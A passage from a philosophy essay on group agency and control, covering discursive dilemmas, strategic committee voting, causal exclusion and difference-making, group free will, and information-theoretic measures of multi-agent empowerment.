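Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He rejects an unstated premise of the argument, that we can identify a group's intention even if no rule connects it to the members' attitudes. We find out what a person intends mostly by asking her, without knowing anything about her neurons. A group can't speak for itself, and a spokesperson can pass on only what she has found out in some other way. To know what a court or a board intends, we therefore have to know what its members think and apply a rule such as majority voting. If every group intention that we can identify follows from such a rule, and no acceptable rule always yields rational results, then some group intentions are not rational.

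Flanagan doesn't think this is much of a paradox. We say a court has ruled for the defendant if most of its judges voted that way, even if their published reasons are inconsistent. He thinks we require some minimal rationality, since if majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, most people would hesitate to say that the group intended any of them. But a group's intention need not fit its beliefs in the way a person's should.

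List and Pettit could reply with what they call a straw vote. The members vote on each question, notice any contradiction, and then vote again on which of their answers to change. This looks more like a group thinking something over than applying a formula. Flanagan answers that, at least as they illustrate it, a straw vote is just another rule, and that courts don't hold one when their majorities conflict. If there are three or more ways to remove the contradiction, the second vote can also produce a cycle in which each option loses to another. Pettit could also appeal to his view that an authorised spokesperson makes something the company's intention by stating it, so she has nothing to find out beforehand. Flanagan could presumably say that she has this authority only because of a rule.

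His objection is quite strong against the claim that no rule links a group's attitudes to its members' attitudes. It doesn't refute the more modest conclusion that the members' attitudes on a question don't settle the group's attitude on that question, because the premise-based procedure is itself a rule. Flanagan describes the procedure's results as consistent but not fully rational, since nobody has reflected on the particular contradiction. Even so, three employees who follow it will end up with a guard that none of them wanted.

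### Members who vote strategically

So far, everyone has voted honestly. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, argues that we often can't expect people to do so. His example is a committee of three that must decide whether to give a junior academic tenure. All agree that tenure requires both good research and good teaching. Member A thinks the candidate is good at both, B thinks only the research is good, and C thinks only the teaching is good. If all three vote honestly, the committee grants tenure under the premise-based procedure and refuses it under the conclusion-based procedure.

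Suppose that B and C care mostly about the final decision and know roughly how the others will vote. Under the premise-based procedure, B votes against the research that he thinks is good and C votes against the teaching that she thinks is good. The candidate then loses on both counts and is refused tenure, as under the conclusion-based procedure. If B and C instead care mostly about which reasons the committee endorses, they will vote for tenure under the conclusion-based procedure, so that the committee can consistently praise both the research and the teaching. The candidate then gets tenure under either procedure. The outcome therefore depends on what B and C care about, and not on the procedure that was supposed to give the group a mind of its own.

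In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit discuss two remedies for dishonest voting. The first is to choose a procedure that suits what the members care about, so that nobody gains by voting dishonestly. Moen replies that the members' preferences then still determine the result. The second is to encourage members to value honesty for its own sake, by approving of sincere votes and disapproving of tactical ones. Moen accepts that this would restore the group's control over its attitudes if it worked, but he doubts that it often would. Members would have to know each other's real opinions, and they would have to disapprove of a dishonest vote even when it gave most of them what they wanted. Changing the procedure is not a complete solution either, because any reasonable procedure for connected questions can reward a dishonest vote in some circumstances, unless it makes one person a dictator.

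How damaging this is depends on how people behave on committees. Moen assumes that B and C know how many votes there will be on each side, which is realistic in a small department but less so in a large assembly or a secret ballot. Some members probably vote honestly out of habit or professional pride, even when they could gain by voting dishonestly.

A group's attitudes can also differ from its members' beliefs when the members vote strategically. In another of Moen's examples, the three members of a political party all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose a policy to cut emissions and, unsure how the others will vote, vote against every premise that supports it, including the premise that emissions cause warming. The party thereby denies something that all of its members believe. Moen concludes that we can't treat the party as an agent that tries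 to form true beliefs, and that we have to look at the members' motives to understand it. That may be right, but the party has still adopted a position that no member holds. His argument is more effective against the idea that groups control their own attitudes than against the idea that their attitudes can differ from their members'.

### A test in the courts

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a test of whether people treat a real group, the United States Supreme Court, as having a mind of its own. The Court's members publish their reasons. In a well-known 1949 case, *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.*, five of the nine justices upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue people from the states in federal court. The five relied on two different grounds, neither of which had majority support. Some later courts followed the justices'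 votes on the separate issues, and others followed the outcome.

The study looks at cases in which a majority of the Court agreed on a holding but only minorities supported each of the grounds for it. According to the study, later judges who think of the Court as a rational agent should give the grounds as much authority as the holding, since a rational agent has reasons for what it holds. If they think of the Court's view as the view of most of its members, they should give the holding more weight.

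Such cases are rare. An earlier catalogue of 146 discursive dilemmas from 1946 to 2010 contained five of them. A search with OpenAI's o3 model, checked by hand, brought the total to 16, but two were too recent for the citation database. For the remaining 14, GPT-5 classified each later mention of a holding or a ground as positive, negative or neutral. The study left out the neutral mentions, scored the rest, and compared the majority's holding with the grounds given in the same case by the plurality (the judges who announced the decision) and the concurrence (the judges who agreed with it for other reasons).

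| Majority's holding compared with | Median difference in score | 95% interval | Cases where it scored higher / lower / the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality's ground | 0.034 | 0.000 to 0.055 | 9 / 3 / 2 |
| Concurrence's ground | 0.030 | 0.007 to 0.141 | 11 / 2 / 1 |

On one-sided tests, the p-value is about 0.04 for the plurality's ground and 0.01 for the concurrence's. The evidence that the majority's holding has an advantage over both grounds is weaker, with a p-value of 0.073, or 0.212 if ties count against it. The holding scored higher than both grounds in only 7 of the 14 cases.

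This is suggestive evidence at best that judges think of the Court's views as those of its majority, because the sample is small and the differences are slight. The study also treats the level of support as the only systematic difference between a holding and its grounds. But a later judge who accepts either ground has a reason to accept the holding, while one who accepts the holding can still reject both grounds. We should therefore expect the holding to fare somewhat better even if the level of support made no difference. It is also doubtful how far the result applies to other groups. The Court decides who wins by majority vote and does not try to reconcile its majorities on the reasons with that outcome. List and Pettit's claim about attitudes applies most clearly to groups that do correct themselves, such as a company that follows a premise-based procedure, and how people treat those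 groups would need to be studied.

### Attitudes without control

The argument shows that a group can hold a judgment that most or even all of its members reject, and that we can't always infer a group's judgment on a question from its members' opinions on that question. This refutes Quinton's translation as a general rule. It doesn't show that the group rather than its members controls which judgments it forms. In his paper on groups as fictional agents, Moen accepts that members' judgments can add up to a contradiction, but he denies that this alone makes the group autonomous. He points out that people who set the agenda can often settle the result. A chairman who wanted the guard could ask the three employees to vote on the premises, and one who didn't could ask them to vote on the pay rise. Either way, the chairman would have chosen the group's decision even though the vote was fair.

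A group with attitudes of its own, such as the village chess club, may also have very little power over what happens. The employees can choose whether to buy the guard, but with only two possible outcomes, their control is at most one bit under either procedure. If the only supplier of guards has gone out of business, their control is zero, whatever the group has decided.

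## Individualism, holism and whether groups control anything

The three employees' company gets its safety guard because a majority accepted each premise and someone phoned the supplier. Once we know how everyone voted and who made the call, it isn't obvious what the company's own decision adds. So even people who accept that groups can hold views of their own may suspect that only individuals make things happen. This suspicion is part of a long dispute in the social sciences between individualists and holists, which Van Bouwel describes as especially lively around 1900, in the 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s.

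### Three claims about individuals

Individualists have made at least three different claims, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others:

- Only individuals exist, and a group is nothing in addition to its members.
- Facts about groups supervene on facts about individuals, so two countries could not differ in their companies or governments without some difference among their people.
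- The attitudes and acts of individuals are the proper explanation of social events. This is explanatory individualism.

The claim that only individuals exist is harder to defend than it looks. All nine justices who decided the *Tidewater* case in 1949 have died, but the Supreme Court still sits, so the Court can't be the same thing as those nine people. An individualist can answer that "the Supreme Court" is a name for whoever the justices are at the time. This dispute matters little to questions about control, because both sides can agree about what happens when the justices rule.

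Almost everyone now accepts supervenience, including the philosophers who think that groups are agents, as Szigeti notes in *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*. The philosopher Brian Epstein is an exception. He argues that facts about a company can depend on its property as well as on people. If lightning burns down an uninsured warehouse at night, the company may be insolvent before anyone has done or thought anything different. We could deal with such cases by adding buildings and bank balances to the facts about individuals, but the puzzle about what the company itself contributes would remain.

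Explanatory individualism doesn't follow from either of the other claims. A traffic jam consists of cars and drivers, and it can't change unless some of them do something different. But if a jam makes you miss a train, we don't explain this by listing the drivers, since other drivers would have delayed you just as long. Explanatory holism is the view that facts about groups explain some social events better than facts about individuals do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* separates the thesis that we can't do without such explanations from the thesis that they don't always need an account of how individuals bring the event about. Few social scientists call themselves holists, according to the same encyclopedia's *Methodological Individualism*. But many offer explanations that a strict individualist would reject or rank lower, such as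 purely statistical generalisations or accounts of a custom in terms of its function.

### The case for explaining by individuals

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that sociology should explain social events by understanding what people mean by their actions. We can understand why a clerk obeys an order or a voter changes party because each has reasons. Weber held that states and companies have no reasons of their own, so when sociologists mention a state, they should mean certain ways people act.

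In the 1950s, the British philosopher J. W. N. Watkins added a standard for when an explanation is complete. Explaining inflation by full employment could be true and useful, but Watkins called this a half-way explanation because it leaves out why employers who are short of workers, or employees who are sure of their jobs, start to charge more. He thought we reach a "rock-bottom" explanation only when we can derive the event from individuals' dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations.

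Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, turned the same idea against his fellow Marxists in the 1980s. Some of them explained institutions by their benefits to capitalism. But even if schools teach children to be punctual and obedient, and this suits employers, it doesn't follow that schools do so for that reason. To show that, we would need to find people who arranged it, or some process that keeps schools of this kind and eliminates the rest. Elster also argued that looking for the individual steps between a cause and its effect makes us less likely to mistake a coincidence for a cause.

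In the 1960s, low unemployment seemed to go with high inflation, and governments hoped to lower one by accepting more of the other. In the 1970s both rose. The American economist Robert Lucas argued that such relations can't guide policy, because when policy changes, people change their expectations and therefore their behaviour. A government that had computed its control over unemployment from the earlier figures would have overestimated it. Salge and colleagues require the probabilities in empowerment to come from intervention, which guards against the same mistake.

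These are good reasons to ask how individuals bring about whatever a group-level explanation describes, but they don't show that the individual details always matter. Lucas's argument depends on people's expectations changing with policy, so it doesn't count against a relation that would hold whatever people expected. A more ambitious argument for individualism would apply even to that kind of relation.

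### The exclusion argument

Suppose a water company has nine directors, who vote seven to two to raise its charges by 5 per cent. Any of four clerks in the billing office can load the new tariff into the computer. On Monday the clerk on duty loads it, and the next month's bills are higher. We would normally say that the company's decision raised the bills.

The exclusion argument denies this. It comes from the philosophy of mind, where Jaegwon Kim used it to question whether mental states, as distinct from states of the brain, can cause anything. Applied to the water company, it goes as follows:

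1. The company's decision supervenes on facts about its directors and staff.
2. The decision isn't identical to those facts, because different votes would have produced the same decision.
3. What the directors and staff thought and did was sufficient to raise the bills.
4. If some fact is sufficient to cause an outcome, then no other fact that supervenes on it is also a cause of that outcome.
5. Therefore, the company's decision didn't cause the bills to rise.

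The fourth premise is the exclusion principle. It is attractive because, if one cause is enough to produce an outcome, a second seems to add nothing. Outcomes sometimes have two sufficient causes, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot, but each soldier could have fired without the other. The company can't decide anything without its people, so its decision isn't an independent cause as a second shot would be.

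The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* divides the replies into those that adopt a different account of events and properties, those that adopt a different account of causation, and those that reject one of the premises. Rejecting the second premise would mean saying that the company's decision is identical to the directors' votes. The decision would then cause whatever the votes cause, but we could no longer say that a different majority would have made the same decision. Most defenders of group agents have preferred to reconsider what a cause is.

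### Causes that make a difference

Kim's argument seems to assume that a cause produces its effect, somewhat as one billiard ball moves another. In *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle* (2009), Christian List and Peter Menzies instead treat a cause as whatever makes the difference to the effect. They test this with two conditional statements:

- If the cause were present in other, similar circumstances, the effect would be present too.
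- If the cause were absent and other things were equal, the effect would be absent too.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo illustrated the idea with a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If we show it a scarlet card and it pecks, we might say it pecked because the card was scarlet. But if the card hadn't been scarlet, it would probably have been some other shade of red, and the pigeon would have pecked anyway. Being red therefore passes both tests, while being scarlet passes only the test for presence.

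Similarly, the water company's decision is multiply realisable, which means that many different combinations of facts about individuals can bring it about. Nine directors can vote in 512 patterns, and 256 of them contain a majority for the rise. After a vote of seven to two, three supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it. The candidates for the cause of the higher bills come out like this:

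| Possible cause | With it, would bills rise? | Without it, would bills stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's decision | yes | yes |
| The exact pattern of nine votes | yes | no, because a similar pattern would also have passed |
| One supporter's vote | yes | no, because six others supported the rise |
| The entry by the clerk on duty | yes | no, because a colleague would have made it |
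| At least five directors voting yes | yes | yes |

The company's decision is a difference-making cause, unlike the exact pattern of votes. In this case, the group-level cause excludes a more detailed individual-level one, which is the reverse of what the exclusion principle implies. List and Menzies argue that whether the principle holds depends on the facts of the case, and they derive conditions under which a version of it does hold.

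If the company's rules required unanimity, for instance, only one of the 512 voting patterns would raise the charges. In the vote, the decision would occur exactly when that pattern did, so both would pass the test. With a majority of one, each supporter's vote also matters, because the rise would have failed without it.

An individualist can accept all of this and point to the last row of the table. The fact that at least five directors voted yes is about individuals, even though it doesn't specify which five, and it makes exactly the same difference as the company's decision. The test rules out an explanation that lists every vote, so whether it rules out individualism depends on which descriptions of individuals we allow. In *The individualism-holism debate on intertheoretic reduction and the argument from multiple realization*, Zahle (2003) makes a similar point about attempts to reduce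 theories about society to theories about individuals. She finds that multiple realisation doesn't defeat a plausible version of individualism.

A holist might answer that "at least five directors voted yes" explains the higher bills only if we add that these people are directors and that the staff treat a majority of them as deciding for the company. With these additions, the description contains most of what we mean by a decision of the company. If so, the remaining disagreement is partly about words. Under a premise-based procedure, the individual-level description would also have to mention a majority on each premise. For a company with several committees, it would soon become too long to be of much use, though it would still be a description of individuals.

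Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees with List and Menzies that Kim's argument relies on a tendentious notion of cause, but thinks they put too much weight on whether an effect is sensitive to how its cause is realised. The clerk's entry shows why one might hesitate to give this test so much weight. The entry didn't make the difference between higher and lower bills, but the clerk's arrival at her desk may fully explain why the tariff changed at 9.04 rather than at 9.30. A finer description of the effect tends to pick out a finer cause, so the test doesn't identify a single level at which the real causes lie.

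### When a group-level explanation is the right one

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, use difference-making to decide when individualist and holist explanations are appropriate. They accept that political events result from what individuals think and do, but they think a group-level explanation is the right one when three conditions hold: what happened can be described at both the group and individual levels, the group-level cause is multiply realisable, and its effect follows however individuals realise it. If the effect depends on how individuals realise the cause, we should explain it at the individual level. Their examples come from research on ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations.

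The rise in water charges meets the conditions. The bills would have been the same if the vote had been eight to one, if a different seven directors had supported the rise, or if another of the four clerks had been on duty that Monday. A journalist who wanted to know why the bills had risen would therefore learn more from the company's decision than from a list of who did what, because the decision would still explain the rise if the clerk had been ill and the list had been different.

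A second decision by the same board fails the conditions. The directors vote to lower the level of a reservoir before a storm, which means opening an old valve that only one engineer knows how to work. He is close to retirement and trusts his own judgment, so he will open it if and only if he believes the dam is in danger. He does believe this, and opens the valve on the evening of the vote. He would have opened it even if the board had voted the other way, and would have left it shut if he had thought the dam was safe. The outcome therefore depends on his opinion and not on the board's decision, even though he appears to have carried that decision out.

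The board's decision was still multiply realisable in the same way as its decision about charges, so multiple realisability is not enough for a group-level explanation. The second case lacks robustness, which the board could acquire by having the engineer train three colleagues who follow instructions. Whether a company's decisions explain anything therefore depends partly on how it organises its work, and the answer can differ between two decisions by the same directors.

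Applying the conditions also requires some judgment about how much the individuals may vary. The higher bills are robust to a clerk's illness but not to a strike by the whole billing office. We can ignore a strike if it is a remote possibility, as we ignore the possibility that all nine directors resign. But if the clerks are already voting on whether to strike, their attitudes belong in the explanation.

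### Ensuring an outcome without producing it

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit defended group control using the idea of program explanation, which Frank Jackson and Pettit had developed in the early 1990s, rather than difference-making. In Jackson and Pettit's example, water boils in a closed glass flask and the glass cracks. A particular molecule or small cluster breaks the glass by hitting the wall with enough momentum. The boiling doesn't strike the glass, but it makes it nearly certain that some molecule will break it, and in this sense the boiling programs for the crack.

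Someone who knew only about the molecule that caused the crack would miss that another would have caused it if that one had not. The boiling explains why some molecule was bound to cause the crack, so Jackson and Pettit call it causally relevant. They call only the molecule causally efficacious, which lets them keep the exclusion principle.

In the same way, a group can arrange for somebody else to step in if one member fails to do her part. Suppose each of the water company's four clerks would refuse to load the new tariff one time in ten, independently of the others. All four would refuse only one time in ten thousand. The company's decision therefore makes it almost certain that the tariff will be loaded, even though each clerk is only 90 per cent reliable. Pettit can then hold both that individual members do everything a group does and that the group controls what they do. He can also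 say that each clerk still controls her own actions, since she remains free to refuse.

Szigeti objects that this isn't enough for control. He means by control over an outcome that it is up to the agent whether the outcome occurs. He grants for the sake of argument that program explanations are useful, but argues that they show only how events could have gone if this molecule or this clerk had not been there. He compares a group's program with a statistical profile. If people of a certain background are very likely to commit a certain crime, the profile programs for the crime in Jackson and Pettit's sense, because if one person who fits it doesn't commit the crime, another very probably will. But it would make no sense to hold the profile responsible. He also objects that words such as "ensure" sound causal, although the program is supposed to cause nothing.

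One might reply that a group writes its own program by adopting a policy or a rule. Szigeti answers that it is members who adopt the rules and give the instructions, so the same puzzle arises about those acts. He adds that when one member refuses and another steps in, the second member also chooses to do so, and a program without causal powers can't have brought about that choice.

His argument is convincing against a program that causes nothing. But a company's policy differs from a statistical profile in a way that matters for measurement, because changing a company's tariff changes its customers' bills, while editing the description of a typical offender doesn't change how many people commit crimes. This suggests the policy has a causal influence, at least if causes are difference-makers, and Szigeti goes on to consider that possibility.

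Many people care about group control because it bears on responsibility. The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but the law held nobody responsible to an extent that seemed to match the harm. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that a suitably organised company can itself be responsible. It must be able to make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, have access to the relevant information, and have the necessary freedom and control. He also warns that wanting to find somebody responsible doesn't prove that anybody is. If a crowd of pedestrians accidentally causes a stampede, and no one did anything wrong, there may be no one to blame.

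Szigeti thinks that a group could be responsible only if it had causal control, and that anyone who attributes such control to groups faces a dilemma. On the first horn, the group's decision rules out its members' attitudes and actions as causes. For example, it took a mob to bring down the Bastille, but no particular combination of people was needed. On the difference-making account, the mob caused the Bastille's fall and the properties of the individuals in the mob did not. Those individuals therefore had no causal control over the outcome, and responsibility for it moves from them to the mob. But people who believe in group responsibility want it in addition to individual responsibility, not in place of it.

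A group and its members may both be causes, as under the rule of unanimity. Szigeti argues that if the same conditional statements are true of both, the group has no causal role beyond that of its members. There would then be no basis for holding the group responsible in addition to them. He concludes that the existence of group agents may be hard to reconcile with the view that members keep full control of what they do on the group's behalf.

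The dilemma is less serious for measuring control than for assigning responsibility. When a group-level cause excludes the detailed pattern of individual acts, each person still controls her own acts. The clerk decides whether to load the tariff, and we can blame her for loading it if the rise is unjust. But the bills would go up even if she refused, because a colleague would load it instead. She therefore seems to have little control over the bills, and the company seems to have more. Szigeti focuses on responsibility for outcomes, where this lack of control matters most.

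When a group and its members are both causes, the group can have control even if it has none beyond its members' control. A company that must act unanimously, for example, can still raise its charges or leave them alone. We would only have to avoid adding the company's control to its members' control as if they were separate amounts.

### Alternatives and free will

Control also seems to require that the agent could have done something else. The philosopher Kendy Hess considers the worry that corporations are "effectively puppets, dancing on strings controlled by external forces". Ish Haji had argued that it is hard for groups to qualify as the ultimate originators of their actions. Hess replied in 2014 that an organisation can form beliefs and desires that have no necessary connection with its members' own. When members act on these, often without seeing the whole they contribute to, the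 organisation acts from its own responses to reasons. She thinks this is enough for it to act freely.

She says little about alternatives, which List (2023) tries to address in *Do group agents have free will?*. He requires an agent with free will to act intentionally, to have alternative possibilities to choose from, and to have intentions that are the difference-making causes of its actions. He doesn't require it to have control over everything that made it what it is. Neither companies nor people have that control, so requiring it wouldn't help distinguish free actions from unfree ones.

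List thinks that organised groups such as firms, courts and states clearly have alternatives. A firm may start discussing whether to enter a new market without having ruled out either option, and a court may convict or acquit a defendant. Economists and political scientists describe such groups as facing choices, and List holds that if we accept their best theories as true, we should also accept that the choices are real.

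List argues that the firm could have alternatives to choose between even if its directors' opinions already settled how it would decide, though he doesn't think that individuals' choices are settled in this way. Suppose that on Monday the firm has no position on the new market. Several combinations of opinions among its directors are compatible with this. Suppose also that some of these combinations lead inevitably to a yes on Friday and the rest to a no. Each combination has only one possible future, but the firm's position on Monday is the same in all of them, so both futures are possible at the level of the firm.

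This kind of openness is of doubtful value. An outsider who interviewed the directors on Monday could work out the result, and might say the choice only looked open to people who hadn't asked. List replies, in effect, that what is possible depends on the level of description, and that the level of agents is the right one for asking what an agent can do. This is a controversial claim about free will in general, and the case of companies makes it no easier or harder to accept.

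List now prefers the difference-making account to program explanation as a way to show that groups control their actions, although he still thinks program explanation works on its own terms. On the difference-making account, a company's action would not occur without its intention, and the intention would lead to the action again in similar circumstances. The individual attitudes behind the intention often fail this test. Many combinations of them would have led to the same action, no single person may have been decisive, and perhaps no member shares the attitude on which the company acts. List adds that a series of earlier decisions can commit a group to something few of its members would support in a fresh vote.

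In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List applies the same three conditions to artificial systems. He asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does, and he allows that the answer can be a matter of degree. He doesn't try to settle whether any present system meets the conditions. He explains causal control in terms of control variables, which are factors whose changes lead to systematic changes in the outcome we care about. A person's intention to vote yes may be a control variable for raising her arm, while the exact state of her neurons is too detailed to be one. In an AI system, one would look for control variables among its representations and goals as well as in its algorithm.

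The paper's idea of a control variable also applies to groups, although the paper isn't about them. The official tariff, not the identity of the clerk on duty, is a control variable for the water company's bills. For the level of the reservoir, the control variable is the engineer's opinion about the dam. This notion of control is also closer to measurement than the others, because an investigator can use it to work out what to vary and what to observe.

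### What empowerment could record

Empowerment measures how much outcomes depend on actions, so it belongs with the difference-making accounts. If the water company can either raise its charges or leave them alone, and the bills always reflect its choice, it has one bit of empowerment over them. If a regulator would impose the higher charge whatever the company decided, the company's empowerment over the charge would be zero. The company's decision can be any number of causal steps away from the bills, provided that the investigator can estimate how the bills would change if the decision did.

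The measure would also reflect the kind of security that program explanation describes. Because four clerks can replace one another, the bills follow the decision more reliably than they would with one clerk, and a more reliable connection generally carries more information. But we couldn't tell from the figure whether this reliability came from replaceable staff, a single devoted clerk or a computer that loads new tariffs automatically, so we can't use it to decide between Pettit's account of how groups exercise control and Szigeti's.

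Empowerment also differs from List's notion of control in that it doesn't require outcomes to match intentions. Suppose the staff resent their directors and always do the opposite of what the board decides, so that a decision to raise charges lowers them and vice versa. The company's intentions fail the test for causing the actions it intends, but the bills still depend completely on its decisions, so the channel has a full bit, as it did when the lamps were always wired backwards. The board could exploit this pattern if it noticed it, at least until the staff noticed too, but otherwise it would always get the opposite of what it wanted despite having a full bit of empowerment.

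More importantly, the formula takes the actions as given, wherever they came from. List's conditions require an action to come from the agent's own intentions, and Hess's puppets fail because their actions come from somebody else's. For a group to control outcomes, the group itself has to settle them, and it isn't enough that they depend on something that bears the group's name. The water company's measured empowerment would be the same whether its nine directors made up their own minds about the charges or voted as the largest shareholder told them to.

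## The combined control of a group's members

A group's decisions take effect through what its members do, however the group makes those decisions. The members' acts therefore limit how much the group can control, and we can calculate this limit without knowing who decided what. We treat the members' joint action profile as a single input and the later state of the world as the output. The table of probabilities then has a row for each profile instead of a row for each act of one person, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for the buttons and lamps.

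### Choosing separately and choosing together

Engineers call a line with several senders and one receiver a multiple-access channel. Mobile phones that share a mast are an example. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, apply the idea to two agents who act on the same surroundings, and they compare two capacities:

C(independent) = max over p(a)p(b) of I(A, B; R)

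C(coordinated) = max over p(a, b) of I(A, B; R)

A and B are the two agents' actions, and R is the resulting state. In the first line, the agents choose independently. In the second, they can follow a common plan, so the maximum covers every possible pattern of profiles. A common plan can also let the agents choose independently, so the coordinated capacity is at least as large as the capacity in the first line.

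Suppose two managers can each send one lorry or none to a building site, and only the number of lorries that arrive matters. Their choices can combine in four ways but produce only three outcomes, because it doesn't matter which manager sends a single lorry. If each manager tosses a coin, one lorry arrives half the time, and none or two arrive a quarter of the time each. The mutual information is then 1.5 bits, and managers who choose independently can't do better. With a common plan, they can both send a lorry in a third of cases, both send none in another third, and send exactly one in the rest. The three outcomes are then equally likely, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

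These figures are the same as for the panel on which two of the four buttons lit the same lamp. One person at that panel could reach 1.585 bits because she controlled all four buttons. To reach it, the two managers need a way to match their choices more often than they would by chance.

The two managers don't need much coordination. Under the best plan, one manager's actions reveal only 0.082 bits about the other's, and capacity rises by 0.085 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues had thought that the gain could never exceed the coordination that produced it. They don't know why it sometimes does, but suggest that the shared information may somehow count twice.

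Coordination helps when people can get in each other's way. In another of their examples, two agents stand side by side on a row of tiles, and each can step left, step right or stay put. A step into the other agent has no effect, so the nine profiles lead to only six outcomes, and coordination raises the capacity from 2.5 to about 2.58 bits. With two empty tiles between them, the agents can't collide, so every profile has its own outcome and the capacity is log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits, whether or not they coordinate.

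For the same reason, the twenty traders' joint capacity is 20 bits whether or not they form a cartel, although only a cartel could choose the outcome as a group. The gap between the two capacities is therefore a poor measure of how well organised a group is.

### How much a plan can add

Capdepuy and colleagues ran a numerical search to find out how large the gain from coordination can be. They took two agents with two options each and four possible outcomes, and restricted each outcome's probability to multiples of a quarter. This allows 35 probability distributions for each of the four combinations of options, and so 35⁴ = 1,500,625 channels. Coordination never more than doubled the capacity of these channels, or of those in further searches with different numbers of options.

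One of their channels reaches the doubling exactly. It is like two heirs choosing between two paintings. If they name the same painting, they get it, and if they disagree, a solicitor tosses a coin. Heirs who choose independently have at most half a bit of control, because they disagree half the time and the coin then decides. If they agree beforehand, they have a full bit.

Coordination can also more than double a group's capacity. Suppose there are 32 paintings, and the solicitor draws lots among all of them if the heirs disagree. The heirs have a capacity of log₂ 32, or 5 bits, if they coordinate, but less than 1.6 bits if they choose independently, whatever strategy they use. If they spread their choices over many paintings, they hardly ever match, and if they keep to one or two favourites, they match more often but can produce few different results. With more paintings, the coordinated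 capacity keeps growing, while the independent capacity stays below 1.6 bits. Large groups often face problems of this kind. For example, a thousand people who want to meet can achieve very little unless they have some way of settling on the same place.

The search also covers only a single step by two agents who start from one fixed situation and see everything that results. Capdepuy and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results extend beyond these assumptions. A company acts over months through thousands of people, few of whom see more than a small part of what it does.

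### One channel for each agent

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), Shah, Polani and colleagues instead give each agent its own channel, from its actions to its future state, and treat the other agents' actions as interference. Each agent finds the best way to use its channel given the noise from the others, and the calculation repeats until no agent can do better by changing alone. To keep the calculation manageable, they approximate the effects of actions as linear and the noise as Gaussian.

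One test of this uses two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each with a motor at its hinge. Each pendulum acts to increase its own empowerment. If one motor is much stronger, its pendulum swings upright and the tendon holds the weaker one back. If the motors are about equally strong, both pendulums can stand upright, but each usually has less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would have.

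Another simulation has a flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. Under the ordinary flocking rules, the agents' average empowerment falls as they come to face the same way, because neighbours pull back any agent that turns. When each agent tries to keep its own empowerment high, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions.

The average over the flock does not measure how much control the agents have together. An aligned flock can presumably still change direction even though each agent has lost most of its individual control, because if all 125 agents turned at once, none would be pulling another back. Measuring their combined control would require calculating a joint capacity, which Shah and colleagues do not do.

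We can't calculate a group's combined control by adding up its members' individual figures. The person at the two-lamp panel had one bit of control if her colleague left the cables alone and none if he swapped them at random, and his control over the lamps depends on her in the same way. If they coordinate, they have one bit between them. Their separate figures can add up to more than that (two bits) or less (none), depending on what we assume about the other person.

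An agent's empowerment also depends on what it can observe about the others. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) put two L-shaped agents on a grid of 64 tiles where they could block each other's moves. The more each agent's sensors revealed about the other's position, the more empowerment it had, except when the agents were unable to collide. This follows partly from the definition of empowerment, since a sensor that registers more of an agent's effects can't lower its score. But it is another reason why the individual scores in a group are not fixed quantities that can simply be added together.

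### Why a decision can't carry more than the acts

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what a group's decision can add to what its members do. If A affects C only through B, then C can't contain more information about A than about B.

Suppose the water company's board has decided on next month's charges and an analyst wants to predict the bills. She has a complete list of what the directors and staff did. If the decision can affect the bills only through those acts, also knowing the decision won't improve her prediction. The decision alone can't be more informative than the list and the decision together, so it can't be more informative than the list.

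This is true however often the board makes each decision. The members' coordinated capacity is a maximum over all patterns of acts, including whichever pattern the board's decisions produce, so the decision can't have more bits of control over the bills than the members' acts have when they coordinate. Organisation can produce more control than the members have when they act separately, as it did for the heirs, but no more than they have when they coordinate.

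Capdepuy and colleagues use the same inequality at the other end of the process. They call the environment a "choke point" because agents' sensors can register actions only through their effects on it. In a company, the members' acts are an earlier choke point, between the decision and the world.

The proof depends on a complete list of the members' acts. If a newspaper reports the board's vote and the share price drops, the decision has had an effect before any clerk carries it out. The proof covers this case because the vote is itself an act of the directors, but a list that began with the billing office would omit it. The list must also allow for instructions that depend on events. Suppose the board tells a trader to sell if the price falls below a certain level. If the analyst knows both the instruction and that he sold, she can infer that the price fell, which she couldn't infer from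 the sale alone. The list therefore has to include what each member would do in each circumstance, as well as what she did.

The inequality also has a more informative form. If D is the decision, A the joint action profile and R the result, then

I(A; R) = I(D; R) + I(A; R | D)

The first term on the right is the part of the outcome that the decision determines. The second is the part that the members determine for themselves once the decision is known. Capdepuy and colleagues show that when two agents coordinate only through a common plan, the second term can't be larger than their independent capacity, however good the plan is.

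If a dispatcher tells the two managers how many lorries to send and they always obey, the second term is zero and the dispatcher's plan can determine up to 1.585 bits. If she gives no instructions, the first term is zero and the managers determine up to 1.5 bits between them, but no one person determines the total number of lorries. Between these extremes, once the sum of the two terms has reached its maximum, the plan can determine more only if the managers determine less. This trade-off is familiar in organisations, where a head office that wants more control over its branches usually has to leave less to the branch managers.

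Most groups are far below the limit. The water company's staff could together produce millions of different sets of bills, but a board that chooses between two tariffs has at most one bit of control. How close a group comes to the limit depends on its voting rules and on whether its members comply.

### The claim that coarser descriptions carry more

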